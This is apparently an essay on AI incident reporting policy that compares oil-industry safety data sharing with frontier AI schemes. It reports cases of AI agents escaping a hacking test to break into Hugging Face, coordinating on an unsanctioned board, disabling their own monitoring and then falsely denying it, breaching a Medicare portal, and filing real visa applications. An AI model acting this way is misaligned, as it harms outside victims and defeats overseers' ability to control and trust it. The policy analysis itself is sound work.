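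One case can't show how often alerts work. The closest statistical evidence is probably Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study of accidents under Responsible Care, but it can't separate the effect of shared information from the effect of the programme's management codes.

Using deaths to measure whether alerts work would take many years. Suppose half of IOGP members' work received a new kind of alert, and the alerts prevented a fifth of the fatal incidents in that half. Researchers would need data on more than 600 fatal incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Members have averaged about 24 a year, so collecting that much data would take about 26 years. Injuries are common enough to give a faster answer, but an alert could reduce injuries without preventing any deaths.

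A more practical trial would send alerts to some rigs a few months before others and check whether crews had made the recommended change, such as refitting a missing guard. Someone would have to visit the rigs to find out, but IOGP's reporting system relies on what companies submit.

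## What frontier AI developers now share about their failures

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of IOGP's annual figures. Six companies have had a formal agreement to share some safety information since March 2025, and a few laws require developers to report their worst incidents to governments. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. About two months later, two groups of companies were planning new bodies to handle incident reports.

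### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's mandate included setting up a secure way to share safety information, but its members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what to share and what legal protection the members needed.

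The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, for example with a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get around a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking into computers or acting autonomously.

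Members share this information only with each other, and only to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. The agreement would probably not cover a chatbot giving a patient bad advice about medicine. Other developers of capable models, such as xAI and DeepSeek, were not members when the six companies signed.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could have either harmless or dangerous purposes. It planned next to test sharing with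 companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

The update contains no counts or rates, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the six companies exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. Readers of IOGP's data can at least see which companies take part and how much work the figures cover.

IOGP's members report accidents in their own operations, while much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members share concerns outsiders who attack or misuse their models. The contrast isn't exact, because a jailbreak also reveals a weakness in the developer's own safeguards, and a model that acted autonomously in a dangerous way could count as a capability of concern. But the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, a web page updated in or after May 2026, still lists the same three categories, and none of them is for damage that a member's own agents have done.

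### What the law requires

Legal duties are closer to accident reporting, but they apply only to very serious incidents.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires only that developers report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several of its rivals have signed, adds specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

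California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
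- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

Under the law, a single incident counts as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

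From 2027 the Office must also produce an annual report of pooled, anonymised information on these incidents. California's report will resemble IOGP's, except that contributing is compulsory and incidents must be far more serious than an injury causing a day off work.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time.

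### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took test answers from its servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

Many copies of one model can run at once, each as a separate agent. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the break-in titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal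 the answers. Another developer that had read only the July news reports might have decided to guard its answers better, which would do little to stop agents from looking for the scoring method.

Hugging Face seems to have discovered the intrusion itself. A reader's comment under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a blog post about incident reporting, says Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI told the public. The commenter also writes that Anthropic started looking at its own logs only after OpenAI's disclosure. SiliconANGLE reported that on 31 July Anthropic disclosed attacks by three of its models. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access during testing, and one attack spread to the systems of a real cybersecurity company.

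A blog comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, OpenAI's disclosure led a rival to find similar failures of its own within ten days. IOGP hopes its safety alerts will have this effect, and here it happened without any formal system.

The reporting laws contributed much less. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. No deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest, since agents had communicated in a way that OpenAI had not approved, but the state would have had to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have argued that the behaviour came out of a test.

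New York's law was not yet in force. OpenAI notified EU authorities, though this doesn't prove that it had to. As GovAI points out, the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. Other developers would therefore not necessarily have learned anything from the notification.

The Forum's agreement was already in place, and the break-in arguably falls under capabilities of concern, which include hacking and autonomy, so OpenAI could have briefed the other five members in confidence. But Hugging Face, the company that most needed the information, was not a member.

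A similar gap exists offshore, where companies may not have to report a falling pipe to any regulator if it misses everyone. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends more reliable ways of identifying whose agent was responsible for an incident, because a company that finds an AI agent intruding on its servers can't warn the developer if it doesn't know which one to contact.

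On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the same break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. An incident too minor for the state's reporting law can therefore still lead to a lawsuit, and developers will presumably consider that before they volunteer information about the next one.

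### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, about two dozen organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools for AI. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. That day the alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Red Hat and Hugging Face itself among the contributors to the draft.

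Members would have to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- an AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without permission
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

The break-in at Hugging Face clearly fits the first description. OpenAI would have had to report it even if the agents believed the real platform was part of the test, because under the draft such a belief "does not remove the duty to report it". The third description does not require a breach, so it covers some events that other industries would call near misses. Members would also report certain other near misses.

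Besides the deadlines Axios lists, Channel Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. If SAFE had existed in July, and all the deadlines had run from the day Hugging Face reportedly detected the attack, the deadlines would have fallen as follows.

| Step in the SAFE draft | Time allowed | Date, counting from 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | None fixed |
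| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours | 19 July |
| Send a first confidential report to SAFE | Four business days | 22 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | 15 August |
| Give an update on fixes | 90 days | 14 October |

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July would have come a day before its confidential report was due. The later steps would have added more by committing the company to explain what it had found and what it had changed. IOGP's fatal incident narratives can take more than a year to appear.

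The draft also asks members to preserve evidence, such as the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the permissions it had. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), this evidence could include a complete timeline of the incident. IOGP's analysts have sometimes received accounts with too little detail to use, and this evidence would make that less likely for reviewers of AI incidents. The draft also lists possible recommendations, including stopping an agent automatically when it is unclear whether the agent is allowed to act on a system. These could eventually serve the same purpose as the Life-Saving Rules for oil workers.

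SAFE would be stricter than IOGP in one respect, because any company that joined would be agreeing to report. But the Linux Foundation describes the plan as a way to learn rather than to assign blame or enforce rules, so it isn't clear what would happen to a member that didn't report.

People and organizations other than the developer could also report an incident to SAFE. Its proposed members include cloud providers, independent researchers and businesses that use AI, so Hugging Face could have reported the break-in even if OpenAI had said nothing. IOGP normally hears about an accident only from the oil companies involved.

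SAFE's drafters compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as the "flight recorder". But the NASA system relies on people's written accounts, whereas investigators normally use flight recorders after accidents. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation also get some protection from penalties, but the SAFE draft has no such "safe harbour" for companies. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and licensed pilot who wrote the CircleID post, adds that aviation reports go to a public body with no power to punish anyone, while the draft would admit governments only as observers.

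Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also not joined the alliance when it published the draft, though Microsoft and Amazon had. OpenAI did join more than 130 companies in a separate call for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. That call did not commit OpenAI to SAFE's reporting rules.

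On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments then. By early December, apparently no one had announced that SAFE was accepting reports.

### The planned Standards Authority

The three large developers outside the alliance are working on a separate plan. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

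Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch an AI safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the Trump administration.

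*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li's Chinese account of The Information's report, describes the Authority's planned work in more detail. The Authority would set norms for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also support outside testing of models before release, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, and certify independent auditors.

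Common norms for incident reports would be useful even if the Authority never collected reports itself. IOGP can add up injuries from dozens of companies only because its guide gives them all the same definitions. Developers have no shared definition of an incident in which an agent exceeds its permissions, so one company might count an attack involving 700 agents as one incident and another might count it as 700.

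The model for the Authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. But FINRA gets much of its power from the federal government. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its work. An authority set up by three companies would have none of this unless a law or contract provided it, and Stan reports that the Authority's enforcement powers are still undefined.

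Its membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, according to Li, but they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The working group had also not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

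One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to worries about risk. Google and OpenAI already belong to the Forum. It has a mandate to share safety information and has said it wants its work to fit with incident reporting. By early December the three companies had apparently not announced that the Authority was operating.

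### What OpenAI publishes about its own agents

OpenAI has also published accounts of its own failures. By 16 October 2026 it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

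These accounts are the closest thing in frontier AI to IOGP's incident narratives, and in some ways they are more open, because they name the company and anyone can read them. Other developers can check whether their own agents could fail in the same way, much as a rig manager can read about a dropped pipe and inspect the cranes.

OpenAI's 19 published cases are much less useful as statistics. IOGP asks for an account of every fatal incident, so a year with fewer accounts normally means that contributing companies had fewer fatal incidents. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and these could be nearly all of its serious ones or a small selection. There is also no figure for how much work its agents did over the same period, comparable to IOGP's figure for hours worked. If OpenAI published only ten cases next year, readers could not tell whether its agents had become safer or the company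 had become less candid.

Even an affected government may not learn of an incident for months. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SAFE's draft would require a member to notify an affected organisation as soon as possible, but OpenAI was not in the alliance that wrote it.

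## The cases for voluntary sharing and for a legal duty in AI

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Some researchers conclude that developers need a broader legal duty to report such events. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, accepts some mandatory reporting but warns that a badly designed duty would make companies share less.

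Supporters of voluntary sharing and supporters of a legal duty both usually argue from aviation or nuclear power. Nobody seems to have proposed an AI association modelled on IOGP by name. The nearest proposal, in the think tank IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, is for large model and cloud providers to form an exchange for detecting and stopping hostile AI agents. Because neither side chose the oil and gas record as its example, that record is a fairly independent test of their arguments.

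### The Forum's case for voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) came out on 12 May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. It distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange of safety knowledge, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred. The Forum wants to keep the two separate, mainly because it thinks companies will be candid only with people they trust.

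The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It says that if taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a legal duty to report, companies "will rationally limit what they share". For example, an engineer at one member company might want to tell the other five that an agent tried to switch off its monitoring during a test. If that conversation started a 15-day legal deadline, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve it first.

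Companies that contribute to IOGP report every death without special protection from lawsuits, although legal fears may explain why some of their accounts give little detail. But the authorities normally know about a death on a rig already, so the company reveals little by reporting it to IOGP. An AI developer may be the only one that knows what its agent did, so disclosure could create a new legal risk. The Forum's argument about trust therefore probably applies more strongly to AI than to oil.

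*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the same difficulty. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need these facts to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what the company knew.

The Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than legal channels do. It argues that if the law defines incidents too broadly, officials will receive so many reports that they overlook the serious ones. If the definition is vague, each company will interpret it differently and nobody will be able to compare their reports.

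Oil companies share near misses that no authority asks about, which supports the Forum's position. But the near misses IOGP selects can't show a trend, and the law can also cover near misses if it names them precisely. British employers must report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as the failure of a load-bearing part of a crane, even if nobody is hurt. AI developers don't yet have an agreed list like this.

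The worry about too many reports also has some basis. Oil companies sent out so many safety alerts that workers seldom read them. A government office with staff to sort the reports should cope better than a drilling crew, but the Forum points out that a law requiring reports doesn't create the capacity to act on them.

Finally, the Forum argues for a narrow scope. Its agreement covers three kinds of information, which members may use only for certain purposes, such as improving their safeguards or designing safety tests. The Forum thinks this brings together the teams that work on each problem and keeps companies taking part.

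IOGP's experience supports starting with a narrow scope and then widening it. It began by collecting only figures and later added accounts of deaths and near misses. Some members ignored requests for less familiar data, but the extra requests did not lead them to stop reporting injuries.

The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but doesn't describe any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found it unclear how members carry out and use the agreement. The Forum's arguments about candour are plausible even without these details, but outsiders can't check whether its members are candid with each other.

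In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) argues from history for letting companies act before governments do. He points out that insurers funded Lloyd's Register to inspect ships and Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices long before governments regulated either. He also gives a recent example. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, gave agents an impossible task, and they tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research group, to look for answers that didn't exist. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no law required it.

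Neely thinks each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. The same pressure existed in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI did, and in Google's case it came from a newspaper. But an agent's victim may not notice the intrusion or may not know whose agent it was. In those cases, the developer can stay silent because nobody else is waiting to publish.

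### The case for a legal duty

Zaheed Kara's first argument for a wider duty, in a September 2026 brief for GovAI, is that current rules miss serious incidents. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers themselves. Fischer and Presta note that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

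Apart from events that cause actual harm, the definition covers only deception that demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026) argue that this works badly because officials often couldn't judge whether an incident qualifies without the information a report is supposed to give them. And if a law covers only mass deaths or enormous damage, the government will learn little from the reports, because it would have heard about those events anyway.

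The EU's rules are broader but unclear. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report of the break-in insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Yet OpenAI may not have had to report it, because the European Commission's guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents isn't binding.

Kara also argues that voluntary investigations have been too limited. Those that followed this year's incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed some that OpenAI's first account had not answered: how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. In August, METR investigated with OpenAI's permission and partly answered these questions. The state laws would not have helped much even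 if they had applied, because they require little more than the date and a short summary.

Evidence from oil and gas supports this argument well. Companies write their own accounts for IOGP, and the deadliest accidents seem to have the least usable ones. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, traced how a warning from a North Sea rig failed to reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew. BP and Transocean seem very unlikely to have included that in a one-page narrative. But independent investigations can be slow. The Board published the third volume of its findings six years after the explosion, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced a model involved in an incident many times.

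The third argument is that nothing makes the lessons reach other developers. The same is true in oil and gas, where each government learns about accidents in its own territory and IOGP does much of the work of pooling that information. The oil and gas record therefore supports having an organisation that spreads the lessons, but it doesn't show that this has to be a government.

Satya Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes this year's incidents to faulty testing environments rather than to models outsmarting their developers. He says years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented these faults. He still thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. If he is right about the cause, the most useful part of a report would be its description of how the company had set up its test, because other developers could check their own setups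 against it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Most of GovAI's recommendations have at least a partial equivalent in oil and gas, though in some cases companies or governments provide it rather than IOGP.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest equivalent in oil and gas |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | IOGP's high potential events, which are voluntary, and some national laws |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | IOGP counts injuries in drilling and construction, before a field produces anything |
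| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Government investigators, such as the Chemical Safety Board |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent was involved | The operator reports for the whole field, so responsibility for reporting is clear |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | IOGP's forms fix what a company reports, but IOGP doesn't check the original records |
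| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | None at IOGP, though Toolbox removes anything that identifies the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and spread the lessons | IOGP spreads lessons but can't make a company fix anything |

Reporting near misses would change the most. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and no one was hurt, so a law that required reports only after harm would not have applied. But a model that leaves its test environment for a live government website could do something worse next time.

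Three US agencies published guidance in October that offers a possible definition. Under this guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions without instructions and gets past the limits its operator had set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications look like a control incident. If an agent had found the live website and then stopped, that would probably have been a near miss.

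The guidance leaves out actions caused mainly by an outsider attacking or tricking the model. The Forum's agreement is largely about outsiders, so a developer could follow both and rarely report the same event twice.

Independent investigation depends on two of the other recommendations, because an investigator has little to work with if a developer has deleted its logs or nobody can tell whose agent carried out an attack. IAPS also recommends identifiers that would let the operators of critical infrastructure verify which agent they are dealing with. These would help with well-behaved agents, but an escaped agent might not present its identifier, so investigators would still need logs from the developer and the victims.

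Even a wide duty can fail if companies don't look for problems. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. It would probably have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, although the police had already held the false tip for more than two months. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company may skip or weaken its risk assessments if the law makes it report only what those assessments find, so they want minimum standards for the assessments.

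### What a safe harbour would protect

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company won't face certain penalties if it reports a problem honestly and on time. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports, accepting much of the Forum's argument about fear. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. IOGP has no such deposit, and a member that stops contributing loses only its place on the list of contributors.

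Aviation has the best-known safe harbour. The US aviation regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report within 10 days, according to *what the evidence list actually defines*, a comparison of the aviation scheme with the proposed SAFE exchange by the company TinyFish. NASA doesn't keep the reporter's identity. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

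A rule copied from aviation would therefore protect many near misses in AI, but it might well exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which had a real victim. Developers could also still be sued, because a regulator can promise not to fine a company but can't promise that a state or an injured customer won't sue. After California's case against OpenAI, a developer's lawyers would probably worry about lawsuits at least as much as about a fine for reporting late.

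The US government hasn't settled how much protection to offer AI developers. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused them a liability shield, telling them "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

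By mid-November the task force had become more lenient. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reported that it was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says this leniency would last 12 months. But Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) mentions legal reassurance only for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. It is therefore unclear how much protection a developer could count on, and a company needs to know that before it decides whether to report its own incidents.

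Bessent's objection is serious. If reporting cancelled all liability, a careless developer could harm someone, file a report and pay nothing. A narrower rule could protect only the report, so that the victim could still sue but would have to prove the case from other evidence. US law already does this for the Chemical Safety Board, whose conclusions nobody can use as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. The Board could investigate Macondo without deciding who should pay, and BP still had to pay billions of dollars.

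Voluntary sharing between companies also relies on legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 helps American businesses share information about digital threats with each other and the government, but Reuters reported in November that the act would expire in December. It was written for attacks by outsiders, so it may not cover a developer's account of why its own agent ignored instructions.

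### A duty for severe incidents and protected sharing for the rest

Many people who have studied the question want both voluntary and mandatory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed mandatory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for other incidents, and a third channel for reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

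The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI are closer to this position than their emphasis suggests. The Forum calls the two kinds of reporting complementary, although it told a government workshop in May that it is not itself involved in mandatory reporting. GovAI wants a wider reporting duty but also safe harbours. They disagree mainly about near misses, which the Forum would leave largely to voluntary channels and GovAI would make reportable by law. For example, GovAI's proposals would have required Anthropic to report its 20 visa applications, whereas under the Forum's approach they might have counted as a minor event that Anthropic could choose whether to share.

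Arnold and Llerena propose narrowing the gap by attaching light requirements to a wide range of events and saving the demanding ones for the most serious. A company could send a simple notice during an incident and a full report afterwards. That would address the Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable analysis. It would also have helped Australia, since OpenAI has admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. For less serious events, the law could let companies combine their reports and remove their names.

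Oil and gas already combines voluntary sharing with a legal duty, since companies normally have to report deaths to a government whether or not they contribute to IOGP. IOGP has therefore never had to show that voluntary sharing works alone. A voluntary AI association would start without most of the legal reporting that IOGP's members do. It would have to persuade developers to disclose events that no outsider knew about, which is much harder than what IOGP asks of its members.

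For the same reason, it may matter which of the two systems develops first. If the law first made developers keep logs and use a common definition, an association could collect the results cheaply. Without the law, the association would have to get its members to agree on definitions and pay for the record-keeping. IOGP's members did agree on definitions, but they had the advantage that deaths and lost workdays are fairly easy to recognise.

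The United States is setting up voluntary reporting first. In August 2026 the White House showed companies the final version of a framework for overseeing powerful models, which contained no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The October guidance then created channels for developers to report incidents and near misses to three federal agencies. The task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires it. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already argued that voluntary reports would give the government good data for setting standards. Those reports would be less useful to other developers unless the agencies passed on the lessons.

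### Whether the leading developers would protect themselves

Critics of self-regulation worry that a body run by the largest developers would serve those developers at the expense of smaller rivals and the public. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, as The Straits Times reported, objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

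The law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to what the companies want in return. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that they have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that would override state laws. A safety association could help them get all three, because its members would have a reason to meet and exchange information and could tell legislators that the industry was already dealing with the problem.

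IOGP's record suggests that the danger depends on the association's powers. A company doesn't need IOGP's approval to drill a well, and its smaller rivals can read the annual reports for free. The large contributors supply most of the data but can't use it to keep anyone out of the market. An AI association that only pooled incident data and published the results would be similarly harmless to competitors. But the planned Standards Authority might test models and certify auditors. If customers or governments came to rely on its approval, its founders could use it to hinder rivals.

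An association can also hurt rivals by keeping useful information from them. The Forum's members share jailbreaks and defences only with each other, so a small developer may remain exposed to an attack that six large companies already know how to stop. Secrecy can be justified, since publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers, but it can decide which ones. IOGP initially shared its early well control lessons only with members, then later opened them to everyone.

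IOGP's example is less reassuring about the risk that voluntary sharing will replace regulation. A company with a poor record can point to its participation, as the earlier comparison with Responsible Care suggested. But governments have not accepted IOGP's statistics in place of their own reports, and regulators have continued to ask its members for more. The risk is greater in AI, because the legal duties are new and narrow and companies are lobbying over them now.

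A legal duty could also favour large developers, because they can more easily afford lawyers and monitoring staff. New York limits this problem by applying its strictest rules only to developers with high revenue, but the exemption leaves some risks uncovered. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from device to device. They want independent incident reporting for open models and agents as well. Neither an association of the largest developers nor a law aimed at them would provide this.

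Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, takes a middle position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the government and others with a stake to take part. The nuclear industry's experience fits this view better than IOGP's does, because the nuclear industry's association could report a failing company to a regulator with the power to shut it down.

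## Anonymity, rivalry and comparable counts among a few AI developers

Any scheme for reporting AI incidents, voluntary or compulsory, needs someone to collect the figures and decide who may see them. IOGP protects its members' anonymity by using company codes, and 58 companies contributed data for 2023. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, which compete for the same customers with similar products.

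### What six companies can work out about each other

Suppose six developers report how often their agents exceed their permissions. As a precaution, their association publishes only the total for the year, without company codes.

| Developer | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Alder | 30 |
| Birch | 8 |
| Cedar | 6 |
| Damson | 3 |
| Elm | 2 |
| Fir | 1 |
| Published total | 50 |

Birch subtracts its own 8 incidents from the total of 50 and learns that the other five developers had 42 between them. Everyone in the industry knows that Alder runs far more agents than the rest, so Birch can use 42 as a rough estimate for Alder, which is 40% above the true count of 30. If Cedar has published all six of its cases, Birch can subtract those too, and the estimate falls to 36. If Damson then tells Birch that it had 3, the estimate falls to 33, only 10% too high.

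The same subtraction reveals very little about an oil company. IOGP's largest contributor in 2020 accounted for 11% of the hours worked. If injuries had been proportional to hours, a rival that subtracted its own injuries from the total would have had an estimate of the largest contributor's injuries that was eight or nine times too high.

Company codes would make the AI developers easier to identify. Birch would recognise its own row and have five left to match, compared with 57 for an IOGP member if every contributor had a row. Birch could pick out Alder's row from the five with little guesswork.

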